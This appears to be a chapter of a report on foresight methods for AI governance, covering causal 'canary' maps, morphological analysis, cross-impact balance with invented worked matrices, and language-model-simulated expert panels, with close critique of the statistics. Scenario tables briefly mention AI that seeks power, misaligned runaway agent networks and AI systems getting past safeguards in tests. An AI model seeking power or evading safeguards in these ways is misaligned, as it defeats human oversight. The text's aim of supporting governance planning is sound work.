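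The same researchers later broke Allison's essay on the Thucydides trap into overlapping pieces, had Gemini 3.1 draw a map of each, and averaged the maps (*Agentic Chunking and Bayesian De-chunking of AI Generated Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*, 2026). The technique could help a government office compare the causal claims in hundreds of policy papers. Like Axelrod's diagrams, though, the maps would show what the writers believe, and the office would need other evidence to judge whether those beliefs are true.

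### Finding early warnings on a causal map

A group can also learn from the shape of a map without calculating any values. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, proposed a way to do this for AI governance. They were dissatisfied with surveys of when experts expect a certain kind of AI to arrive, which don't show why the experts disagree or what to watch for in the meantime. Other projects measured recent progress in AI without working out which kinds mattered most. Cremer and Whittlestone wanted a group of experts to identify the advances that would open the way to many others, which they called canaries, after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. A canary is one kind of signpost, an observable event chosen in advance as a sign that a given scenario is unfolding.

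The method has these steps:

1. The organisers choose an event of concern, such as AI that can manipulate elections effectively.
2. They choose experts from several fields and ask what milestones lie on the way to it. The questions should fit each expert's daily work. A machine learning researcher can describe the limits of the methods she uses, and a psychologist can say which human abilities machines lack. The organisers then turn the limits into milestones.
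3. The experts draw arrows between the milestones. An arrow from X to Y means at least that progress on X allows further progress on Y. They can draw separate graphs and merge them after discussion, or draw one together and vote where they cannot agree.
4. They look for milestones with many outgoing arrows, and for bottlenecks that block the only route to something important. These are the canaries.

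Cremer and Whittlestone described how this might work for voter manipulation but did not run the study. Researchers would interview people who run online political campaigns, including those who operate fake accounts, about what holds them back. The interviewees might say that voters stop chatting once they realise they are talking to a bot. Specialists in machine learning, child language and evolution would then map the language skills that a more convincing bot would need. One of these skills, such as detecting emotion in text, might be a canary. The interviews could be the weakest part of this plan, since people who manipulate voters for a living have little reason to be frank about it.

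Their other illustration includes an actual graph. The event is high-level machine intelligence, which they define as AI that matches an average adult on the main mental abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. Cremer had already interviewed 25 experts, in fields including computer science and neuroscience, about what prevented machine learning from reaching that level. They named 34 limitations. Cremer and Whittlestone treated these as milestones, drew the arrows themselves and found three possible canaries:

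- representations that separate the parts of what a system perceives and let it attach symbols to them;
- flexible memory, meaning the ability to store knowledge, recognise when it applies and use it again;
- the ability to reason about things that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention.

The explanation of flexible memory covers one incoming arrow and five outgoing ones. The incoming arrow comes from compact representations, which a system needs because it cannot store everything it perceives in full. Flexible memory would help the system reinterpret old data, learn from changing data, learn continuously, act when rewards come long after the actions that earned them, and draw analogies.

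The count of arrows depends heavily on how the experts divide up the milestones. Learning from changing data and learning continuously are closely related, and if the experts had named them as one ability, flexible memory would have four of these outgoing arrows instead of five. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge similar overlaps between other milestones. The count also gives every arrow equal importance. Weights could correct this, but Cremer and Whittlestone treat them as optional and warn that numbers may create a false sense of certainty on very broad questions.

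A canary must also appear early enough to be useful. On the earlier map with insurers, the incident (I) is the only event with more than one outgoing arrow, leading to both S and R, so it would be the canary for a federal law. That might help a company preparing for regulation, but an official who wants to prevent the harm would need to extend the map backward to earlier signs, such as AI systems getting past their safeguards in tests.

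### Canaries and the public

Cremer and Whittlestone wanted the warnings to reach citizens as well as officials. Regulators could use a canary to decide which research to monitor, and forecasters could estimate when it would arrive. A canary could also prompt a participatory technology assessment, in which the public studies a technology and discusses what they want from it. Public attention and money for such discussions are limited, and a specific warning would help organisers choose a topic and invite the people most likely to be affected. Cremer and Whittlestone cite Taiwan's open consultations on technology policy as a success, and suggest that AI companies and research groups could run assessments too.

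The experts would still have to explain why a canary matters, because few citizens will attend a meeting about detecting emotion in text, while many might want to discuss bots that persuade people not to vote. Cremer and Whittlestone also concede that their method starts only after somebody has chosen the event of concern, and suggest that citizens might help choose it.

Cremer and Whittlestone list many limitations of their method. A poorly understood milestone probably contains several smaller ones, and later research may reveal new arrows that turn other milestones into canaries. The map has no timescale, so a canary might arrive just before the event it was supposed to warn of, leaving no time for discussion. A false canary could draw attention away from something more important. They still suggest a low threshold for choosing canaries because they think watching a few false ones is better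 than missing a real one. But a threshold that is too low would leave officials with a long list and no priorities, which is the problem the method was meant to solve.

They also worry that a good map could speed up AI development by showing researchers which problem to work on next. Avoiding this risk conflicts with the aim of public participation, because AI companies can read any graph that citizens can. The organisers could publish only the canaries and withhold the rest of the graph, but then citizens would have to trust the warnings without seeing the reasons for them.

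Cremer and Whittlestone defend the method by arguing that governments would otherwise rely on individual scholars' estimates, which they expect to be wrong more often than the structured judgement of a group. Their illustrative map cannot support that claim, because two people drew all the arrows and no group of experts checked them. They call the map far from definitive and the method a prototype. They say the method's accuracy can be studied only by trying it and tracking its predictions as AI research advances.

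## Morphological analysis and the network of AI futures built from it

The maps described so far start with events that somebody has thought of. In general morphological analysis (GMA), a group instead lists the ways the future could vary and then works out which combinations are possible. The astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed the method at the California Institute of Technology in the late 1940s. *Applications of General Morphological Analysis* (Álvarez and Ritchey, 2015) gives examples from some 80 articles, on subjects from engineering design to creative writing. Three researchers at a US intelligence university later applied GMA to advanced AI and built a network from the results.

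### Dimensions, conditions and combinations

Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, sets out the steps. The group breaks its problem into dimensions and gives each one a short list of possible conditions. Choosing one condition from every dimension produces a configuration, which describes one possible state of affairs. A small version for AI law might look like this:

| Dimension | Possible conditions |
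|---|---|
| Federal statute on frontier AI | None; a statute without audits; a statute requiring outside audits |
| Audit standards | None published; an accepted standard |
| State AI laws | In force; overridden by the federal statute |

There are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 configurations. In general, the number of configurations is the product of the numbers of conditions:

v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ

Here n is the number of dimensions, and v₁ to vₙ are the numbers of conditions in each. The product grows quickly. Ritchey's example has seven dimensions with six conditions each, which gives 279,936 configurations. At one minute per configuration, a group working day and night would need more than six months to look at them all.

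### Cross-consistency assessment

The group can avoid most of this work by examining pairs of conditions. If two conditions cannot hold together, every configuration that contains both is impossible, and a computer can delete them all at once. This is cross-consistency assessment. The number of pairs grows much more slowly than the number of configurations, as figures from Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, show for dimensions with four conditions each:

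| Dimensions | Pairs of conditions to check | Configurations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 96 | 256 |
| 6 | 240 | 4,096 |
| 8 | 448 | 65,536 |

Ritchey distinguishes three reasons for striking out a pair. Some pairs are contradictory by definition. In a study of Swedish bomb shelters, for example, the option to build only in the largest cities contradicted the option to give everyone the same quality of shelter. Other pairs conflict with what people know about the world, such as reducing earthquake risk by preventing earthquakes. The third reason is normative: the group considers the combination undesirable. Ritchey warns that groups should use this reason with care and label it clearly. Otherwise, a group planning for AI incidents could strike out "serious incident, no federal law" because it would be a bad outcome, and so delete a future it needs to prepare for.

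In the small example, state laws cannot be overridden if there is no statute, so ruling out that pair removes two of the 12 configurations. The group might also decide that Congress would not require audits without a published standard, which removes another two and leaves eight. A group that expects the statute itself to order the standard would keep ten. The two groups disagree about only one pair, so the disagreement is easy to find and discuss.

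According to Ritchey, checking whether each pair of conditions fits together typically removes 90 or even 99 per cent of the configurations. The check also exposes vague definitions, because people can't judge whether two conditions fit together until they agree on what each one means. Officials can use the remaining configurations to answer what-if questions. For example, if an official selects "no federal statute", the computer shows that state laws must be in force and that an accepted standard may or may not exist.

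Checking conditions in pairs can miss some impossible configurations, because three conditions can be compatible two at a time but impossible together. For example, an agency may have enough money for any two of three programmes but not all three. The group has to look for such cases among the configurations that remain.

### How the table becomes a graph

The table can be drawn as a graph in which each condition is a node and a line joins every two conditions from different dimensions that can hold together. The small example has seven nodes and 16 possible lines, of which 14 remain after the group strikes out two pairs. A possible future is then a set of nodes, one from each dimension, that are all joined to one another, which mathematicians call a clique. With three dimensions, each of these cliques is a triangle, and the graph contains eight, one for each surviving configuration.

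Ritchey also draws a simpler graph in which the nodes are whole dimensions. He joins two dimensions only if at least one pair of their conditions conflicts directly. In the example, the federal statute is joined to both audit standards and state laws, but those two are not joined to each other because they affect each other only through the statute. If the group added a direct conflict between them, it would count the same restriction twice and might delete possible futures.

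The lines in both graphs have no direction, unlike the causal arrows in a scenario map. A line between "accepted standard" and "statute requiring outside audits" means that the two can coexist. It doesn't show whether either would help bring about the other. Cross-impact balance, a related method, adds judgements about which conditions promote or hinder which others.

### A survey of 46 conditions

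Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, used GMA to describe the futures that advanced AI could bring. They divided the subject into 14 dimensions, in three classes:

| Class | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Technological transition | Capability; diffusion; speed of transition; accelerant; technical paradigm; timeline |
| Socio-technical ecology | Race dynamics; dominant risk; technical safety risk |
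| Control | Safety techniques; actor; region; international governance; corporate governance |

Diffusion, for example, describes who has advanced AI when it arrives. The technology may be decentralised (widely available as open-source software), multipolar (held by leading companies in several countries) or centralised (confined to one laboratory or government programme).

Kilian and colleagues report 47 conditions, but their table of ratings contains 46, as does *AI Alternative Futures*, the worksheet Kilian gave to respondents. Four dimensions have four conditions each and ten have three. That makes 46 conditions and 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 configurations, which matches the number of configurations they report. If one of the three-condition dimensions had a fourth condition, there would be 47 conditions but 20,155,392 configurations. The error is therefore in the count of conditions and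 doesn't affect the number of configurations.

The study had five steps:

1. Experts rated the likelihood and impact of each condition.
2. The researchers removed inconsistent pairs and averaged the ratings of the two conditions in each remaining pair.
3. They turned the conditions into a network and looked for closely connected groups.
4. A computer sorted the pairs into clusters with similar values.
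5. The researchers wrote a scenario from each cluster.

GMA groups normally meet to discuss the pairs, but Kilian and colleagues used a survey because they thought knowledge of advanced AI was too scattered and disputed for one group. They approached AI companies, machine learning researchers, defence and intelligence analysts, and online forums on AI safety. They received 79 usable surveys on likelihood and 42 on impact. Many experts found impact harder to judge because they had to imagine the consequences of something that had not happened. People with only basic knowledge gave more extreme and varied ratings than those with more experience.

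### What the ratings mean

Respondents chose from five verbal steps, from "highly unlikely" to "highly likely", which the worksheet tied to percentage bands. The researchers averaged the answers and reported them on a scale from 0 to 100. These are some of the likelihood ratings:

| Dimension | Average ratings | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline for advanced AI | Under 20 years 42; 20 to 40 years 66; over 40 years 43 | 151 |
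| Diffusion | Decentralised 49; multipolar 66; centralised 38 | 153 |
| Speed of transition | Slow 33; moderate and uncontrolled 55; moderate and competitive 55; fast 45 | 188 |
| International governance | Weak 44; moderate 49; strong 43 | 136 |

The probabilities of the three timelines add up to 151 per cent. Advanced AI can arrive for the first time only once, so they should total no more than 100 per cent unless the timelines overlap. The first two do overlap, from 2035 to 2040, but overlaps could explain the total only if the chance of AI arriving in the overlapping years were at least 51 per cent.

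More likely, respondents rated each condition separately, and the survey didn't require their answers to add up to 100. Someone who had no idea when advanced AI would arrive could reasonably choose "even chance" three times, and three ratings of 50 make 150. Ratings were high across the whole survey. If every dimension's ratings added up to 100, the 46 likelihood ratings would average about 30, but they average 54, close to the middle of the scale. Some conditions can occur together, such as monopolisation and an arms race, which explains part of the excess. Kilian and colleagues acknowledge that not all the conditions exclude one another, yet they sometimes call the ratings probabilities.

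Dividing each timeline rating by 1.51 would give 28, 44 and 28 per cent, which add up to 100. The results would look like probabilities but would not be, because nobody was asked to divide 100 per cent among the three timelines.

The order of the ratings within a dimension is more informative. Respondents rated multipolar diffusion more plausible than centralised diffusion, by 66 to 38. A fast takeoff, in which AI improves itself from human level to far beyond it within minutes or days, scored only 45. Kilian and colleagues took both results as a sign that researchers were losing confidence in the older view that a single system would suddenly outstrip everyone. The governance ratings are less useful. Weak, moderate and strong international governance scored 44, 49 and 43, so a policymaker cannot tell whether most respondents were unsure or whether the ratings of confident optimists and pessimists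 cancelled each other out.

In *AI Alternative Futures*, his call for participants, Kilian asked people to rank the impact of each condition from the greatest potential benefit to the greatest potential harm. A low impact score therefore means a good outcome, however large its effects. Fast takeoff scored 88, an arms race 86 and influence-seeking by AI systems 84. Strong international governance, which would change a great deal, scored 15, while weak governance scored 73. Respondents clearly thought governance mattered, even though their likelihood ratings barely distinguished its three forms.

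### What a correlation of 0.994 can mean

Kilian and colleagues next calculated correlations between the dimensions. A correlation ranges from −1, when two sets of numbers move in exactly opposite directions, to +1, when they move together perfectly. The highest was 0.994, between the dominant risk and the technical safety risk. The correlation between the timeline and the actor that develops advanced AI was 0.993.

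The researchers scored each dimension by averaging the ratings of its conditions. This discards the most important information, which is how the ratings differ between conditions. Suppose one respondent is nearly certain that advanced AI will arrive within 20 years and rates the three timelines 95, 5 and 5. Another is nearly certain that it will take more than 40 years and rates them 5, 5 and 95. Both have an average of 35. A correlation between such averages cannot show whether early arrival favours companies over governments, because the timeline score doesn't distinguish early from late.

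The score reflects how generously a respondent used the scale. Someone who rates everything as likely will have high averages for every dimension, and a cautious person will have low ones, so the dimensions will appear to move together. Correlations as high as 0.994 are also rare in opinion surveys. They are easier to get from a few averages than from dozens of separate answers, and a correlation calculated from only two points is always +1 or −1. Kilian and colleagues do not state how many points they used.

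Correlations between single conditions are more meaningful. Fast takeoff, for instance, had a strong negative correlation with a timeline of over 40 years. If this comes from individual answers, people who expected one tended to doubt the other, which is useful evidence about schools of thought among the respondents. But Kilian and colleagues also suggest that a change in one condition could influence another. Respondents did not assess this, because they had been told to judge each condition independently.

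The network has the same weakness. Kilian and colleagues linked conditions whose ratings correlated above 0.6, and a computer divided the resulting network into two communities. One included fast takeoff, an arms race, weak governance and a timeline under 20 years. The other included cooperation, strong governance and a timeline over 40 years. They describe these as a fast, centralised group and a slower, more distributed one.

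The impact ratings suggest that the computer simply separated the alarming conditions from the reassuring ones. Of the conditions listed in the ratings table, all those in the first community scored 53 or more for impact, and almost all those in the second scored 47 or less.

The researchers also searched the network for cliques, which in this network are sets of conditions whose ratings rise and fall together. These conditions need not be compatible. The second community, for example, contains both moderate and strong international governance, and both multipolar and decentralised diffusion. A clique here is therefore not necessarily a possible future, as a clique with one node from every dimension would be in a graph of compatible conditions.

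### Averaging pairs and sorting them into scenarios

Kilian and colleagues estimated the likelihood of each pair of conditions by averaging their two likelihood ratings. AGI had a rating of 51 and a competitive takeoff 55, so the pair received 53. If the ratings were probabilities, 53 would be impossible, because two conditions cannot be more likely to occur together than the less likely one is to occur. The joint probability could be anything from 6 to 51 per cent, and it cannot be worked out from the two ratings alone. It would be 28 per cent if the conditions were independent, higher if one made the other more likely, and lower if one made the other less likely. The same method would give a fast takeoff and a slow one a joint score of 39, although they cannot both happen.

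The averages also hide differences in impact. Fast takeoff (88) combined with strong international governance (15) has the same average impact score, 51.5, as multipolar diffusion (56) combined with moderate capability (47), even though the first pair is a severe test of a powerful institution and the second is an unremarkable middle course.

The study's cross-consistency assessment is hard to follow. These 14 dimensions give 981 pairs of conditions from different dimensions. Including pairs from the same dimension brings the total to 1,035, or 1,081 if there really were 47 conditions. Kilian and colleagues report 1,120 pairs after removing redundant and inconsistent ones, so they must have counted some pairs more than once or made a mistake in the total. Their only example of an inconsistent pair is a condition paired with itself. They also don't report how many of the 15 million configurations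 remained, which is the usual result of such an assessment.

They then used K-means clustering to sort the pairs. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, and the computer places a centre for each. It assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats this until the groups stop changing. Here the computer grouped pairs with similar scores, whether or not their conditions belonged in the same future. The researchers chose four clusters, ordered from the lowest scores to the highest, and assigned each condition to one of them. From these they wrote four scenarios:

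| Scenario | How advanced AI arrives | Politics | Main dangers | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Slowly, from a new paradigm that is widely available | Countries turn inward | Cyberattacks and other misuse | After about 2062 |
| Accelerating Change | Fairly quickly, at leading companies in the West | AI monopolies gain power over states | Society changes faster than institutions can adapt | About 2042 to 2062 |
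| Shadow Intelligent Networks | Through many AI agents that adapt to one another across networks | A few companies dominate | Misaligned goals and runaway networks | About 2042 to 2062 |
| Emergence | Suddenly, in a secret programme in Asia | An arms race, with some companies nationalised | System failures and AI that seeks power | Before 2042 |

The scenarios are varied and easy to remember, but two of them contain conflicts that cross-consistency assessment should catch. Kilian and colleagues introduce Accelerating Change as an uncontrolled transition and then describe it as a competitive one, although they define the two as alternatives. They call Shadow Intelligent Networks a low-capability future, yet its central condition, an "AI ecology", involves systems that reach human and superhuman ability in several fields.

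They judged Emergence somewhat unlikely, which probably overstates its likelihood. Three of its conditions, a fast takeoff (45), centralised diffusion (38) and a timeline under 20 years (42), have an average rating of 42. If the ratings were independent probabilities, the chance of all three would be about 7 per cent. The conditions may well support one another, which would raise the chance, but to no more than 38 per cent, the lowest of the three ratings. The scenario's many other parts could lower it further.

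### Breadth as the aim

Kilian and colleagues anticipate this kind of criticism. They write that they aimed to outline the breadth of plausible futures, not to predict a particular path, and that they consider such predictions untenable. Kilian told participants the same thing and described the survey as a way of placing conditions on a spectrum from best to worst. When a reader commented on the call, he admitted that the survey was "rather ambiguous" and that he was learning what not to do.

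The list of dimensions is useful because it combines technical questions, such as whether current methods will be enough, with political ones, such as who will build the systems. A planner who works through it is less likely to overlook one of them. The ratings also give a rough record of opinion in 2022 that can be checked against later events.

The defence is weaker for the clusters. Breadth requires unusual combinations as well as many of them, and clustering by similar scores tends to push the unusual ones into the middle. A government might most want to study a fast takeoff under strong international governance, to see whether the institutions it hopes to build could cope. That pair is among the 981, but no scenario is built around it. The researchers also compare the scenarios by likelihood, and a claim that one future is less likely than three others needs better support than an intention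 to be broad.

A group could repair much of this without a new survey by directly judging the 981 pairs drawn from the 46 conditions, which would take about 16 hours at one minute per pair. The surviving configurations would be the consistent futures, and the group could choose a few that differ as much as possible.

### Structural risk and simulation

Kilian later proposed another way to study how conditions affect one another in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024, last revised May 2025). The paper covers structural risks, which arise from the way AI interacts with society, so no single accident or attacker accounts for them. For example, a company may release a system before testing it properly because a rival is about to release one. If the system then fails, the competition is also a cause. Kilian traces such risks to the forces of trust, power and incentives.

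He is particularly concerned with feedback loops. Distrust between two countries can lead each to put untested AI into its defences, which gives the other more reason for distrust. A morphological table could list "high distrust" and "untested AI in use" as compatible, but could not show that each increases the other over time.

Kilian proposes to study these loops in stages. Researchers would first build an index of structural risk from four kinds of data:

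- how quickly AI is spreading;
- how far companies and armed forces have integrated it;
- whether governments and companies are adopting or abandoning safety policies;
- how dependent people and organisations have become on it.

They would put every measure on a common scale, such as 1 to 100. Some of the data already exist, for example at the OECD and in Stanford's AI Index, but the rest would have to come from expert judgment.

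The index would then supply the starting conditions for an agent-based model, a simulation in which each person, company or government follows simple rules. The researchers would run it hundreds or thousands of times with different rules and present the resulting paths as scenarios. Officials and companies would then play through some of these scenarios in wargames to test their decisions.

In a model of the federal law on frontier AI, developers might release systems sooner when a rival is close behind, and each early release might raise the chance of an incident. Legislators might act once public alarm passes a certain level. The researchers could then add an audit requirement and see whether incidents become rarer or developers merely delay their releases until the audit is over. Unlike the averages in the 2022 study, such a model makes explicit how one development leads to another.

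Kilian has proposed this programme but not carried it out, and he warns that a model with too many agents becomes useless. The rules would also need evidence. If a law passes in 300 of 1,000 runs, that 30 per cent depends on how alarmed the simulated legislators must be before they act, and nobody has measured that threshold in Congress. Combining the index's four measures into one total would bring back the problem of averaging, since a country with heavy dependence on AI and strong safety policies could get the same score as one with little of either. The researchers would do better to keep the measures separate and look for results that persist when they change the rules, much as Osoba and Kosko checked whether their map's predictions held when they changed the weights.

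## Cross-impact methods: which combinations of developments hold together

Kilian and colleagues asked experts to rate each condition separately, so their data could not show whether one condition would help bring about another. In cross-impact methods, experts judge these influences directly. They give probabilities in cross-impact analysis, the older method, and small whole numbers in cross-impact balance, where a computer then finds the combinations of developments that the numbers support.

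### Probabilities that contradict one another

Gordon and Hayward introduced cross-impact analysis in 1968. Experts estimate the probability of each event, then its conditional probability given each other event. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, suggest that a company could apply this to its competitors' new models, funding rounds and start-ups, and test how its own next release would affect them.

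Experts' answers can easily break the laws of probability. Suppose an expert puts the chance of a serious incident at 60 per cent, the chance of a federal law at 28 per cent, and the chance of the law if the incident happens at 50 per cent. The chance of both is then 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 per cent, which is impossible because it exceeds the overall chance of the law. With the first two figures fixed, the third cannot exceed 28/60, or about 47 per cent.

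Longer lists leave more room for such mistakes. For ten events, the experts give ten single probabilities and 90 conditional ones. Half of the conditional ones could be calculated instead, because the probability of X given Y, together with the two single probabilities, determines the probability of Y given X. Any of these 45 unnecessary estimates may be inconsistent with the rest.

Checks on pairs can miss contradictions here too. If three rival bills each have a 50 per cent chance of passing, and the passage of any one would cut the chance of each of the others to 20 per cent, then each pair has a 10 per cent chance of both passing. These estimates are consistent for any two of the bills. For all three, they are impossible, because the chance that at least one passes would have to be at least 150 − 30 = 120 per cent.

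The question also has two meanings, so carelessness is only part of the explanation. With the invented figures in the three-event example, learning that a law has passed raises the chance that an incident has happened from 60 to 80 per cent. The law is evidence of an incident because incidents help to produce laws. But an expert asked how a law would change the chance of an incident may well say it would fall, since the law makes companies more careful. Both answers are reasonable, but only the 80 per cent belongs in the calculation. Koessler and Schuett describe cross-impact analysis as a way to establish correlations, but a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know what the release would cause.

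Software can adjust the figures until they fit together, but it cannot identify which judgement was wrong. In the example of the incident and the law, an analyst could lower the conditional probability to 47 per cent, raise the chance of the law to 30 per cent or lower the chance of the incident to 56 per cent. Koessler and Schuett think consistency might make forecasts more accurate. They found theoretical arguments for the accuracy of cross-impact analysis but no empirical studies of it.

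### Cross-impact balance

Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle, a researcher at the University of Stuttgart, developed cross-impact balance in 2001. One criticism of the older method was that expert judgements are too weak a basis for complicated calculations. His method, which Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, sets out mathematically, needs only addition and comparison:

1. The group chooses descriptors, the factors that matter, and gives each two or more possible states.
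2. For every pair of states from different descriptors, experts judge how strongly one promotes or hinders the other. The usual scale runs from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes).
3. The analyst picks one state from each descriptor and adds up the scores that these chosen states give to every state in the matrix.
4. The combination is consistent if each chosen state has a total at least as high as every rival state of the same descriptor. Ties are allowed.

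In symbols, the total for state l of descriptor j is

θⱼ(l) = Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l)

where zᵢ is the chosen state of descriptor i, and Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l) is its score for state l. The combination is consistent if θⱼ(zⱼ) ≥ θⱼ(l) for every descriptor j and every state l.

Cross-impact balance is stricter than cross-consistency assessment, which removes only pairs that cannot exist together. Cross-impact balance also removes combinations that could exist but that, according to the experts' judgements, would tend to change into different ones.

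### Eight combinations tested

A small matrix for AI governance could have three descriptors: whether another serious incident happens, whether a binding law or voluntary rules govern frontier AI, and whether the leading laboratories are racing or slowing down. The scores below are invented. Each row shows how its state affects the state in each column.

| | Incident | None | Law | Voluntary | Racing | Slowing |
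|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Incident** | | | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| **None** | | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Law** | −1 | +1 | | | −2 | +2 |
| **Voluntary** | +1 | −1 | | | +2 | −2 |
| **Racing** | +2 | −2 | −2 | +2 | | |
| **Slowing** | −2 | +2 | +1 | −1 | | |

Racing hinders a law by 2 because the laboratories would lobby against it and legislators would worry about falling behind other countries. An incident promotes a law by only 1.

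The combination of no incident, voluntary rules and racing is inconsistent. Voluntary rules give "incident" a score of +1 and racing gives it +2, for a total of +3, while "none" gets −3. The combination assumes no incident even though its other two states strongly favour one.

The next table gives the total for each chosen state. Because every pair of scores in this matrix adds to zero, the rival state has the same total with the opposite sign. A combination is therefore consistent if none of its three totals is negative.

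| Combination | Incident or none | Law or voluntary | Racing or slowing | Survives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident, law, racing | +1 | −1 | −3 | No |
| Incident, law, slowing | −3 | +2 | +3 | No |
| Incident, voluntary, racing | +3 | +1 | +1 | **Yes** |
| Incident, voluntary, slowing | −1 | −2 | −1 | No |
| None, law, racing | −1 | −2 | −2 | No |
| None, law, slowing | +3 | +1 | +2 | **Yes** |
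| None, voluntary, racing | −3 | +2 | +2 | No |
| None, voluntary, slowing | +1 | −1 | −2 | No |

Only two combinations sustain themselves. In one, laboratories race under voluntary rules and an incident happens. In the other, a law is in force, laboratories slow down and there is no incident. On these scores, a government that wanted to move from one to the other would therefore have to change more than one thing at once.

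### Changing one score

If the experts decide that an incident would do more to promote a law, they might raise that score from +1 to +2 and lower the matching score for voluntary rules to −2. The racing combination would still hold together, but only because of a tie. If they raised the score to +3, the racing combination would fail, leaving only the combination with a law.

The computer can also trace how a combination changes by repeatedly replacing every state that has a stronger alternative. With the score at +3, the racing combination first acquires a law, then the laboratories slow down, and finally the incidents stop. This sequence is plausible, but its steps are not periods of time, and their order can depend on the switching rule. Weimer-Jehle describes four such rules. They all identify the same consistent combinations, but they can produce different sequences and end in different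 cycles.

The combination with a law is just as fragile, because it depends on one disputed judgement about Congress. In the matrix, a slowdown by laboratories makes a law more likely (+1), perhaps because they want their rivals bound as well. But Congress might then see no need for a law. Changing that score to −1 rules out the combination with a law, which is the safer future, and leaves only the racing combination in the results.

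Weimer-Jehle proves that the analyst can multiply all the scores affecting one descriptor by the same positive number without changing which combinations survive. Experts therefore do not have to agree on what +2 means in absolute terms, or use it in the same way for laws as for laboratories. But they do have to score all the influences on any one descriptor on the same scale. If a political scientist scores the effect of incidents on a law and an economist scores the effect of racing on the same law, they may mean different things by "strongly", and that difference could change which combinations survive.

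Like a fuzzy cognitive map, the method adds influences together, so an effect that depends on a combination of developments needs an extra descriptor. Weimer-Jehle proves that, with enough extra descriptors and states, the method can represent any system with a finite number of states, though each addition gives the experts more influences to score.

### Consistent does not mean likely

The method uses no probabilities, so if two combinations survive, that does not mean each has a 50 per cent chance. The method can also exclude a situation that lasts for years. With the score for incidents at +3, the racing combination is inconsistent, but it would still describe the world until Congress passed the law. For an official planning only to the end of 2028, that could be the whole period.

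Analysts sometimes also use a cross-impact matrix to rank factors by influence and find the best place to intervene. *Stability of cross impact matrices* (2022) found that such rankings can change significantly and that some matrices have no stable ranking. Matrices with few direct links are more prone to these problems, so a hurried group that leaves many cells at zero should be especially wary of naming a most important factor.

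Koessler and Schuett advise AI companies to ask for probabilities rather than scores. Probabilities are better for a company deciding how much to spend on a danger, because a list of consistent combinations cannot show how urgent any of them is. Scores are probably enough for an early discussion of how law, competition and incidents affect one another, and they avoid the contradictions described above.

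### Studies of AI

Koessler and Schuett cite a 2023 journal article on the global AI landscape as their one example of cross-impact analysis applied to advanced AI. The article is the published version of the survey by Kilian and colleagues. That survey was not a cross-impact analysis, because respondents judged neither conditional probabilities nor how developments influence one another.

A real cross-impact balance of the survey's 46 conditions would need 1,962 scores, two for each of the 981 pairs, because the two conditions in a pair may affect each other differently. At one minute per score, the scoring would take about 33 hours.

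More recent studies of AI's future have used related methods. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, used expert consultation and morphological analysis to write five scenarios to inform policy, including a plateau in capabilities. SBS's *2023/2024 Study on Future Societal Scenario for 2025–2040* (2025) covers AI and geopolitics, and combines probabilistic modelling with a Delphi process, in which experts answer anonymously in rounds and see a summary of the answers between rounds. Cross-impact balance itself is typically used in energy, climate and sustainability research, according to ZIRIUS's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, at the Stuttgart institute where the method originated.

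One reason may be the time these methods take. Koessler and Schuett estimate that a cross-impact analysis can take up to several months, and judgmental distillation mapping also requires a lot of experts' time. Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* notes that analysts can save some of that time by taking scores from published research or estimating them themselves. A newer proposal is to do without experts entirely.

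### A language model in place of the panel

Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, had a single language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, play a panel of five experts. They tried the method on Germany's energy transition up to 2050. The roles covered policy, technology, infrastructure and markets, society, and the European and global context.

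The simulated panel chose 15 descriptors, such as policy stringency and public acceptance, and gave each three states. It then scored how each state influences the states of the other descriptors and rated its confidence in each score from 1 to 5. Its members were instructed to argue and not to agree too quickly, but they had to reach one answer on every item. A matrix of this size has 1,890 scores, and the states can be combined in more than 14 million ways.

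A computer then produced 10,000 pathways from 2025 to 2050, in five-year steps. For each pathway, it added random shocks and varied the scores at random, with larger variations where the panel had been less confident. Ten simulated stakeholders, including "industry" and "civil society", compared four of the pathways and chose one. Three more simulated experts turned the chosen pathway into figures for energy models, such as a carbon price.

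The chosen pathway reaches net-zero emissions, but this is weak evidence about Germany because the stakeholders were told to prefer pathways that do. The treatment of policy is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to copy the method for AI governance. In the chosen pathway, climate policy becomes strict in 2045 because of a random draw. The panel had made policy stringency one of the factors that change by chance between periods, so the timing did not depend on its judgements about what leads governments to act, which would be the main question in a study of AI law.

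Ross and Ross report no comparison with a panel of human experts or with real outcomes, and their paper has not been peer-reviewed. The random variations show whether a scenario persists when the scores change slightly, but they are centred on the model's scores. If its score for an influence is wrong, most of the 10,000 pathways will contain roughly the same error. Ross and Ross also published more than 250,000 words of transcripts so that readers can check every decision. This is an advantage over workshops that record only their conclusions, although the reasoning in a transcript can be persuasive even when the score is wrong.

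### Cheap panels and common opinion

Ross and Ross claim that simulated panels could produce new scenarios in days instead of months, at almost no extra cost. This answers part of the cost objection, because a small organisation could afford a first matrix and repeat the analysis whenever circumstances changed.

But a panel is useful largely because its members make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. If five experts each have a typical error of one point and their errors are independent, the typical error of their average is 1/√5, or about 0.45. If the correlation between their errors is 0.8, the typical error is √((1 + 4 × 0.8)/5), or about 0.92, so adding the other four experts reduces the error by only about 8%. Nobody has measured this correlation for simulated panels, but it is probably high when one model plays all five roles, because they share the same training. Ross and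 Ross mention that different models could play the experts, which might reduce the correlation.

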